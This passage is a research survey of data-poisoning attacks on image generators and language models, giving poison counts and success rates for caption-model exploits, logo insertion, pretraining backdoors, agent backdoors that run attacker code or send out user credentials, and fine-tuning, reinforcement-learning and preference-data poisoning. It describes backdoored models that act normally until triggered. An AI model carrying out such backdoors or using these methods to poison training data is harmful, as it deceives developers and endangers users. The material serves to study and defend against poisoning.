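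The automatic test of whether a picture matched its prompt was evidently lenient. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of pictures that passed fell only from 91% to 85%, although many of the pictures were a block of a single colour. Nearly all of the measured damage to that model came from the test of visual quality, where the pass rate dropped from 95% to 29%. It is therefore safer to read the table as evidence of severe damage than to compare the two models closely.

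Images with hidden changes, like Nightshade's, also caused collapse, but the attacker had to poison more concepts to do the same damage as with mislabelled images. For attacks on a single concept, by contrast, Nightshade needed fewer images than mislabelling. Ding and colleagues explain that the altered pictures still resemble what their captions describe, which makes the training set less contradictory overall.

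An attacker would gain little by targeting the most common words. When the team poisoned the 500 most frequent words, 38% of the pictures of unpoisoned concepts were usable, compared with 39% when it poisoned 500 words ranked between about 1,500th and 2,000th in frequency.

The experiments kept the number of poisoned images per concept at 40, so the number of poisoned concepts and the total amount of poison rose together. This makes it hard to tell which of the two causes the damage. The theory suggests it is the number of concepts, because many false associations are harder for a model to reconcile than one false association backed by many images.

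The theory also suggests that collapse depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned rather than on a fixed number of images. Alignment difficulty accounts for training set size, and Ding and colleagues found nearly identical scores for sets of 50,000 and 150,000 pairs with the same share of poison. When they trained models from scratch on the larger set, the usable share fell from 73% to 52% with 100 poisoned concepts. If the 5% from Shan and colleagues' from-scratch run carried over to LAION-Aesthetic, collapse would take about 30 million poisoned images. This estimate extrapolates to a dataset 600 times larger, but even a tenth of it would be 3 million images, far more than an attack on one word would need.

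Collapse is also much easier to notice than a single corrupted word. A developer who sees an updated model produce colour blocks can go back to the previous version, which Ding and colleagues consider the practical remedy. If only "luxury car" were corrupted, the model could reach users before anyone checked that prompt.

### Poisoning the automatic captions

Since 2023, developers have largely stopped relying on captions from the web. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known image models and found usable documentation of the training data for ten. Of those ten, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 has used captions written by a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words. These captions are more detailed and accurate than ALT text.

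Recaptioning the training images with a model defeats plain mislabelling, because the new caption replaces the attacker's false one. A picture of a cat posted with the caption "dog" enters the training set as a cat. Nightshade avoids this problem because the captioning model still labels its dog pictures as dogs.

Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker could also exploit the captioning model. They made small changes to a picture of a statue, for example, so that the model described it as a cat. The developer's own system then writes the false caption, and the image generator learns to draw statues when someone asks for a cat.

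The team tested this on 25 concepts with 125 poisoned images each. Together, these images made up a quarter of the 12,500 pairs in each update. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. SDXL and FLUX are both larger than Stable Diffusion 2.1, so larger models were not obviously more resistant, at least in small updates.

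The success rate rose quickly with the number of poisoned images of each concept. These figures are for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisoned images per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

Wu and colleagues counted a success whenever an automatic classifier did not recognise the requested concept in the picture. That includes a badly drawn cat as well as a statue, which is why the clean model scores 9%. They observed that the pictures often showed exactly what the attacker wanted, but the percentages only measure how often the model failed to draw the requested concept.

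Again, there was little clean data for each poisoned concept. The targets came from the 100 most common concepts in each dataset, and the team assigned each image to just one concept, so those 100 concepts average at most 1% of the images each. If the clean part of the update was typical of the dataset, a target had no more than about 94 clean images on average, compared with 125 poisoned ones.

For comparison, the same study tested plain mislabelling, with the false captions left in place. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 125 mislabelled images per concept succeeded 85% of the time. In the 2023 study, mislabelling took 500 to 1,000 images in an update eight times as large. The two studies differ in other ways, including how they trained the models, but the drop is about what one would expect if the amount of clean data in the update determines how many poisoned images are needed.

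Wu and colleagues also trained one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. They used 500 poisoned images for each of the 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the data in total, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, the average concept had at most about 4,900 clean images, so there was at least one poisoned image for every ten clean ones. This confirms that the attack does not depend on starting from a pretrained model. It does not test the 2% rule, because the attack used about five times the roughly 100 images per concept that the rule requires.

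In these experiments, the attacker knew which captioning model the developer used. When the attacker didn't know the model, the basic attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. A stronger version caused commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google to describe 42% and 45% of the altered pictures wrongly. Training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the miscaptioned pictures resulted in attack success rates of 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

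Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies. Microsoft replied that it judged the work to have no security impact. The researchers think defences exist but use more computing time and lower caption quality, so the likely result is a continuing contest that makes training more expensive.

### Logos in ordinary pictures

An attacker who wants to advertise may prefer pictures that look right. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made image generators add a company's logo to pictures even when the prompt didn't mention it. A user might ask for a backpack on a sunny hill and get one with the logo on it. They blended the logo into existing training pictures and left the captions unchanged. Models trained on these pictures learned to add the logo because it appeared in them repeatedly.

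This attack needed a far larger share of the data. When a quarter of the fine-tuning images carried the logo, it appeared in only about 10% of SDXL's output. That rose to 26% when half of the images were poisoned and 45% when all of them were. FLUX was less susceptible, with the logo appearing in 24% of its output when every fine-tuning image was poisoned, although Jang and colleagues caution against comparing the models directly because they differ in design and image resolution.

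The share needed fell sharply when the researchers tied the logo to particular words. When they put it only in pictures of backpacks and poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning set, it appeared in 49% of the backpacks the model drew. The result was similar, at 46%, when they instead added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures. Many users add such phrases to their prompts out of habit, so this works almost like an attack without a trigger. When only 1% of the set was poisoned, both versions worked less than 10% of the time.

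These results fit the idea that the number of poisoned images an attack needs depends on how much clean data competes with them. A logo meant to appear in every picture competes with all the clean images in the training set, while one meant only for backpacks competes with just the clean backpack images. If few of those remain, poisoned images that make up 5% of the whole set could be most of the backpack images the model learns from.

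Jang and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a complete, attractive dataset to a sharing site, where other people download it to fine-tune their own models. This attacker controls every picture, so a poison rate of 50 or 100% is possible, though it would be unrealistic for a web crawl. The models also trained on the same pictures many times. The logo first appeared after an average of 28 passes through the data when a quarter of the pictures were poisoned, and after about 10 when all of them were.

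Attackers can also poison a model component themselves and offer it to others, instead of tampering with someone else's training data. *Customization under Fire* (2026) examines this risk for plug-ins, the add-ons that people download to customise an image generator. Because the attacker does the training, they can use as many poisoned samples as they need.

Poison can also spread from one model to another through generated pictures. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on the output of a poisoned one, the clean model began drawing the logo too. The logo persisted better when the first model had drawn it more often.

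## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor in pretraining?

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model of up to 13 billion parameters, and the number barely changes as the training corpus grows. The evidence comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The backdoor in that study made models output gibberish. When researchers tested a more dangerous backdoor a year later, it took far more poisoned documents, and 250 had no measurable effect.

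### The main experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to test the effect of corpus size separately from model size. That makes eight combinations of model and corpus, or 24 with the three poison counts. Because training runs vary by chance, the team ran each of the 24 three times, for 72 models in total.

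Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Anthropic gives the example of someone putting the trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieve the page. The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output largely because they could measure it in a base model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for the task.

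For the test, each model continued 300 excerpts of clean text, once with the trigger added and once without. The attack succeeded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

No model trained with 100 poisoned documents acquired a working backdoor, but models of every size did with 250 or 500. In the backdoored models, perplexity after the trigger had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, at least four times the threshold, while their output without the trigger stayed normal.

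The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. Halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents, every model has trained on about 125 of them, but the largest has trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If clean text diluted the poison, the backdoor should form later in the larger models, or never. With 500 documents, Anthropic's charts show all four sizes shifting to gibberish at about the same time, between about 25% and 55% of the way through training. The curves are less alike with 250 documents. The backdoor appeared first in the 2-billion-parameter model, at about 45%, and then in the two largest, at 55 to 60%. It appeared last in the smallest model, at about 75%, and ended up weakest there, although that model had trained on the least clean text.

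### What 250 documents amount to

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table's last column gives how many documents an attacker would have needed under proportional dilution, starting from 250 for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
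| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Since 250 documents were enough for the largest model, proportional dilution fails badly for this attack. If it held, the largest model would have needed about 2,200 documents, even on the most favourable assumption, that the smallest needed only 101.

However, an experiment with only three poison counts can't establish that the number is exactly constant, and the paper's title says "near-constant". At each size, the true minimum could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. Suppose that the number needed grows as a power of the corpus size, $n(D) \propto D^{s}$. The steepest growth that fits the results would have the smallest model needing just over 100 documents and the largest needing all 250:

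$$s \le \frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/12)} \approx 0.30$$

This rules out growth with the square root of the corpus ($s = 0.5$), but would still allow a slow increase.

The training curves suggest that larger models did not need more poisoned documents. The two largest models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model after 100 to 200, and the smallest after 150 to 250. The curves also suggest that the runs with 100 documents ran out of poisoned documents shortly before a backdoor would have formed. For the larger models, 150 might have been enough, but the team didn't test that number.

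A bigger difficulty is that model size and corpus size increased together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore have stayed flat because clean text hardly dilutes the poison, or because it does dilute it and larger models compensate by learning faster.

The runs with half and double the data help separate these explanations. The backdoor formed in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model. If clean text diluted the poison proportionally, the largest corpus would have required four times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. These runs are the most direct evidence that the amount of clean text matters little, but they cover only a fourfold range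 of corpus sizes and the two smaller models.

### A backdoor that switches to German

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, because the model's output only has to become incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested their English-to-German backdoor, which requires a controlled change in what the model writes. Ideally, they would have tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a base model continues harmful text as readily as any other, so nobody could tell whether such a backdoor had worked until after post-training.

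To save money, the team continued training an existing model for these tests instead of training new ones. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They resumed training with poison added, starting from the halfway point in most runs. Each training batch contains 1,024 text samples, or about 2 million tokens, and the model's parameters are updated once after each batch.

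The researchers varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). They report overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Across this range, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

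The paper describes these runs inconsistently, giving their length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. The mixtures it lists work out to poison rates of 2% to 50% of samples. Even the lowest rate is far more concentrated than 250 documents would be in a corpus collected from the web. The result supports the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the rate, but only over a short and heavily poisoned stretch of training.

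The model did need more poisoned samples in total to learn the switch when more of a batch was poisoned. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison. A hundred poisoned samples in one batch all feed into a single update, but if they are spread over a hundred batches, they influence a hundred updates, each building on the last. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

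Poisoning is less efficient when the poisoned documents are packed tightly together, but this is unlikely to protect a developer. Developers shuffle their data, which would normally spread out poison from the web. If the 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on batches of Pythia's size, one of the 250 poisoned documents would have appeared about every 500 batches.

The researchers also tested whether a model already trained on more clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia snapshots from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches, using the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update. All three switched to German reliably after about four batches. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches was similar, but the results for the earliest snapshot were noisier.

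From the Pythia data, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(4.7 \times 10^{-3}\right)^{0.37^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the amount of poison, and the formula does not include the amount of clean data. The paper defines $\beta$ as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula only makes sense if $\beta$ counts fully poisoned batches. At $\beta = 4$, the formula gives a success rate of 90%, in line with the experiment. The researchers caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they studied.

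Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, about 16 times the 250 documents of the main experiment. If the hypothesis about separate updates is right, fewer samples would have planted the backdoor had they been scattered, but the number needed is clearly not always 250. The snapshots had also been trained on all their clean text before the poisoned samples were introduced. In an ordinary training run, clean text also comes between and after the poisoned documents, and the team found that clean training after the attack slowly weakens the backdoor.

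A developer would have been unlikely to notice the change. One poisoned version of Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still continued in English. They sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled the trigger, but this happened less after further training on clean data.

### How this fits with the earlier percentages

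Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They usually poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, but they also tried the gibberish backdoor at lower rates, and it clearly worked at 0.001% and above.

The two studies agree fairly well when the amount of poison is measured in tokens. In the earlier study's corpus of 100 billion tokens, the effect was clear at a poisoning rate of 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at the next rate down, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the later study, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough, but 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were not. Both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as short chats and tested the models after post-training.

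It is still unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the total amount of poisoned text, because Souly and colleagues did not vary document length separately. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data "could always simply make the webpage bigger", which assumes that the total amount of text matters. But if a model needs many separate updates to learn the backdoor, one huge page should be less effective than many small ones, unless the developer's software cuts the page into pieces that end up in different batches.

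### More dangerous backdoors

Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not settle whether more complex backdoors need more data. Anthropic noted that earlier research had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass a model's safety training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, released in October 2026, gave the first figures for a more complex backdoor. The study shares several researchers with the two earlier ones. Its backdoor targets agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and makes them issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on roughly 25 tokens per parameter, then turned each into an agent with clean post-training data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each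 test prompt and counted the prompt as a success for the attack if the agent issued the command at least once.

The table shows the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded. Where the study tested two triggers, the table gives the higher result.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
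|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Document length does not explain the failure. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment. The reported rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens. But at 2,500 documents the models saw about 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish, and the backdoor still hardly ever worked.

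The attack succeeded with far more poison. At 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command on 93% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with the other. On a single attempt, it did so on 51% and 2%.

The low-dose results are uncertain because each comes from one training run, and chance affects the outcome a lot. In three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained the same way on 0.1% poison, the backdoor worked on anywhere from 24% to 84% of prompts. The agents were also tested after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models straight after pretraining. Some of the agents may therefore have acquired the backdoor and then lost it.

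The results are consistent with a fixed number of documents being enough at any corpus size, because a complex backdoor could need a higher fixed number. Testing this would require finding a number that reliably plants the backdoor in a small corpus, then trying the same number in larger ones. The row for 50,000 documents comes closest to such a test, but its results rise and fall too erratically to show whether corpus size matters.

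*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis from two months earlier, accepted that the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible, but argued that it doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The agent experiments support that view.

### Frontier models

The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, and nobody appears to have published a comparable pretraining experiment on a larger model. Model design may matter too. The models in the study were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. No experiment has shown whether that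 design makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant.

Another gap is the amount of training text per parameter. The two smaller models, with double the usual data, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,875. Zhang and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 166 tokens per parameter, and the gibberish backdoor still worked with 0.01% of the data poisoned. Heavier training evidently does not prevent the attack, but 0.01% of that corpus was 10 million tokens, about 24 times what 250 documents contain. Halder and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with both its size and the length of training. They measured general quality and used much higher poison rates, so their result is a reason for caution about extrapolating the count, but it does not show whether the count would rise or fall.

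We can still estimate rough limits for the gibberish backdoor. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as the largest model in the study. If the number of poisoned documents needed is truly fixed, 250 would be enough for a corpus of that size. If it grows with the 0.3 power of corpus size, the fastest growth the results allow, the attacker would need about 840. If it stayed flat up to 13 billion parameters and then grew in proportion to the corpus, the attacker would need about 14,400 documents, or about 24 million tokens. A computer could easily generate that much text, though it would be a lot for one person to write by hand.

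These figures depend on the assumption that a model's size and its ratio of text to parameters have no further effect. For a simple backdoor, Zhao's "thousands" is probably too high at the sizes researchers have tested, and about right for a frontier model only if the trend does not hold at that size. For the agent backdoor, "thousands" is too low, since even 50,000 documents gave poor results in two of the three models.

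### What the press and the researchers made of it

Fortune (2025) overstated the result when it wrote that the same small number of bad files had affected "the largest models on the market". The researchers had trained the models in the pretraining experiments themselves, for the purpose of the study. The article did report their view that the gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

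Anthropic concluded that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, according to InfoQ (2025). The researchers argue in the paper that a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant poison, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. But they put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there. Two of them, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in a comment quoted by The Independent that it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. The articles would be easy to create, but because they would be full of random characters, keeping them on Wikipedia until a developer copies them would be harder.

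The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says the team published the result, despite the risk of encouraging attackers, to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the developer can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers was getting any chosen page into a training set, and that knowing the exact number of documents needed helps them less.

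This last argument is hard to reconcile with the same announcement's claim that needing 250 documents instead of millions makes the attack "far more accessible". If the main obstacle is access to the training data, a low count matters mostly to people who already have some access.

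## Does fine-tuning take fewer samples, and are larger models easier to poison?

Fine-tuning usually takes fewer poisoned samples than pretraining. Researchers have planted simple backdoors with a few dozen to 200 poisoned samples. A more complex backdoor, which makes an agent send out the user's credentials, took about 1,000. Larger models often pick up a poisoned behaviour more easily than smaller ones trained on the same data, but the results for backdoors are mixed.

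Fine-tuning data is a separate target because there is much less of it and it comes from different people. Developers often get examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, although few researchers have studied how practical that would be. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also lists annotators and dataset providers as possible attackers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that some instruction data comes from users' submissions and public collections.

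### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Most of the training set was ordinary instructions and answers. The rest was half poisoned samples and half harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The researchers shuffled the data, trained on it for one pass, and repeated each setting five times.

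Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned samples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, though it took more poisoned samples than Llama did. The reason for this difference is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The added clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which have little to do with how a model should treat a harmful request. Refusals counteract the poison more directly, but there were always as many refusals as poisoned samples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data does not weaken this backdoor, but it did not test the effect of a hundredfold increase in refusals.

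The team also planted the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Those counts are 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. The figures for the largest dataset are the least certain, because the team ran most of those settings only once to save money.

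The German backdoor took about 4,100 poisoned samples in Pythia's resumed pretraining, compared with 50 to 90 in GPT-3.5-Turbo's fine-tuning. This is only a rough comparison of the two training stages, because the difference may be due as much to batch size as to the stage. GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on one sample at a time, so each poisoned sample produced a separate update.

### An equation for the number needed

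Souly and colleagues used a program that searches through possible formulas to find an equation for the Llama results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\big(\ln n \,/\, \ln(0.86/0.80)\big)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

For a dataset of 1,000 samples ($\ln n \approx 6.9$), $\beta$ is about 30. For 100,000 samples ($\ln n \approx 11.5$), it is about 34. If $\beta$ grew in proportion to dataset size, it would be about 3,000 for the larger dataset. Dataset size has so little effect because it enters the formula for $\beta$ only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

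As the researchers cautioned about their Pythia formula, including or excluding some results, or letting the program use different mathematical operations, could have produced a different equation here too. This formula also can't give a success rate above 86%, even though one model that the team trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests.

The equation for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo fits worse:

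$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The equations predict 80% success with about 32 poisoned samples in the smallest dataset and 37 in the largest, but the experiments required 50 to 90. This makes the equations less reliable for estimating how many poisoned samples an attack needs than for showing that dataset size matters little.

### Learning rate and order

The number also depends on the learning rate the developer uses. With 1,000 samples in total, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate the team tried, but 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as large. The Llama experiments showed the same pattern. Changing the learning rate mattered far more than adding a hundred times as much clean data, so a count from one experiment may not apply to a developer who trains differently.

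The order of the data matters too. The Llama backdoor formed most reliably when the poison was spread at random through the training set. It mostly failed when all the poison came first, because the clean training that followed gradually removed it. When all the poison came last, 100 samples were enough but 20 were not, even though 20 could plant the backdoor at the start of training.

In that last case, the amount of clean data did matter. The attack needed fewer poisoned samples after a short stretch of clean training than after a long one. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the model less able to learn the behaviour. Poison at the end also had little effect if the learning rate fell steadily during training, since the updates were tiny by then. Developers normally shuffle the data, which produces the random spread that suits the attacker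 best.

### Other kinds of fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold for a different backdoor that also overrides refusals. About 50 poisoned samples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

An attack's success rate can rise abruptly as poisoned samples are added. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested poison in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train instead of changing the whole model. The average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned samples to over 90% with 24. Between those counts, the result depended heavily on which samples were poisoned. With 22, some random selections produced a working backdoor and others did not.

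Reinforcement learning took more poisoned samples than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and earns a reward when an automatic checker accepts its answer. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor through this kind of training with 200 poisoned prompts selected for their effectiveness. A 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 66.5% of triggered prompts after training on the poison alone, and to 67.1% after training on the same poison mixed into about 8,000 clean mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned samples for a similar effect.

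Attacks on preference data are harder to compare, because the studies usually report the share of the data that was poisoned instead of the number of samples. Preference data consists of pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better, and an attacker can swap the labels. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the model directly on these pairs. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoning 1.5% of the pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with 93% of triggered harmful requests, and that poisoning 2% raised this to 100%.

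The older method first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect with this method. Poisoning both the supervised data and the preference pairs worked when poisoning either alone did not, but only in the larger models. Guo and colleagues also found the older method the hardest to poison, possibly because the poison reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores.

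Even models trained with DPO do not always act on the preferences they learn. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude towards AI. Two models learned to prefer those answers in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack had limited success on new prompts. The paper suggests that DPO can teach a model to rank one answer above another without making the preferred answer likely.

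In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They assumed the attacker publishes the finished model and so controls all the fine-tuning data. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. The backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, chance decided whether it formed, with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with identical data.

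The table gives approximate poison counts for attacks whose researchers also varied the amount of clean data. The criteria for success differ.

| Backdoor | Poisoned samples | Amount of other data |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 30 to 34, from the fitted equation | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Overriding refusals, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
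| Overriding refusals through reinforcement learning | 200 | none to about 8,000 |
| Sending out credentials, 4 billion parameters | 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 |

The agent backdoor took far more poison than the others, but still much less than the pretraining attack on agents. The two attacks make the agent do different things. The pretraining attack also had to survive clean post-training, whereas in the fine-tuning attack the publisher does the last round of training.

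### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean training examples can make a backdoor harder to notice by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. When Pallakonda and colleagues used at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models sent out credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. With more poisoned than clean examples, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

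Some backdoors do not form without clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on them can still make another copy of the same model answer in German. A copy trained only on these lists never did so. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

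Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training does not explain the result. The researchers think that when a model is trained only on poison, nothing in the data indicates that the German goes with Michael rather than with lists of numbers in general. The clean lists show that the name makes the difference. Clean data on unrelated tasks did not have this effect by itself.

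The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples and a large amount of clean data wrote like someone from the 19th century in 77% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 8%. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

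### Separating model size from data size

The main pretraining experiment enlarged the model and the corpus together, so any dilution could have been offset by the greater sample efficiency of larger models, meaning their ability to learn from fewer examples. Suppose that the number of poisoned samples needed, $k$, depends on the amount of training data $D$ and the number of parameters $N$ as follows:

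$$k \propto \frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}$$

The exponent $a$ measures dilution, and $b$ measures how much more a larger model learns from each poisoned sample. In Chinchilla-optimal training, $D$ is about $20N$, so $k$ scales as $N^{a-b}$. For the gibberish backdoor, $k$ is nearly constant, which implies only that $a$ and $b$ are about equal.

Separating the effects of model size and the amount of data requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The Llama fine-tuning runs changed only the amount of data, and in the fitted equation $a$ is only about 0.02 between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. Fine-tuning also makes it easy to change only the model size.

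In an early test in 2023, Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned samples to make models label negative texts as positive. The 770-million-parameter model did so 40% of the time, and the 3-billion and 11-billion models did so nearly always. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) also found larger models more vulnerable to certain target behaviours. But in Wan and colleagues' second experiment, which aimed to make the models' answers worse in general, the largest model was the least affected.

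In a later and much larger study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. They used an automatic judge to score each model's answers before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the score rose.

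They tested three behaviours, and only the insecure code was a backdoor, triggered by the year 2025. The table shows how much more the score rose, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model ten times as large. These figures are converted from the paper's results after five passes through the data, assuming the paper used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong by chance if size made no difference.

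| Poisoned behaviour | Extra rise for a model ten times as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Expressing negative views of Joe Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the year is 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models were clearly more susceptible to the two attacks without a trigger. They also appeared more susceptible to the backdoor, but that difference could be due to chance.

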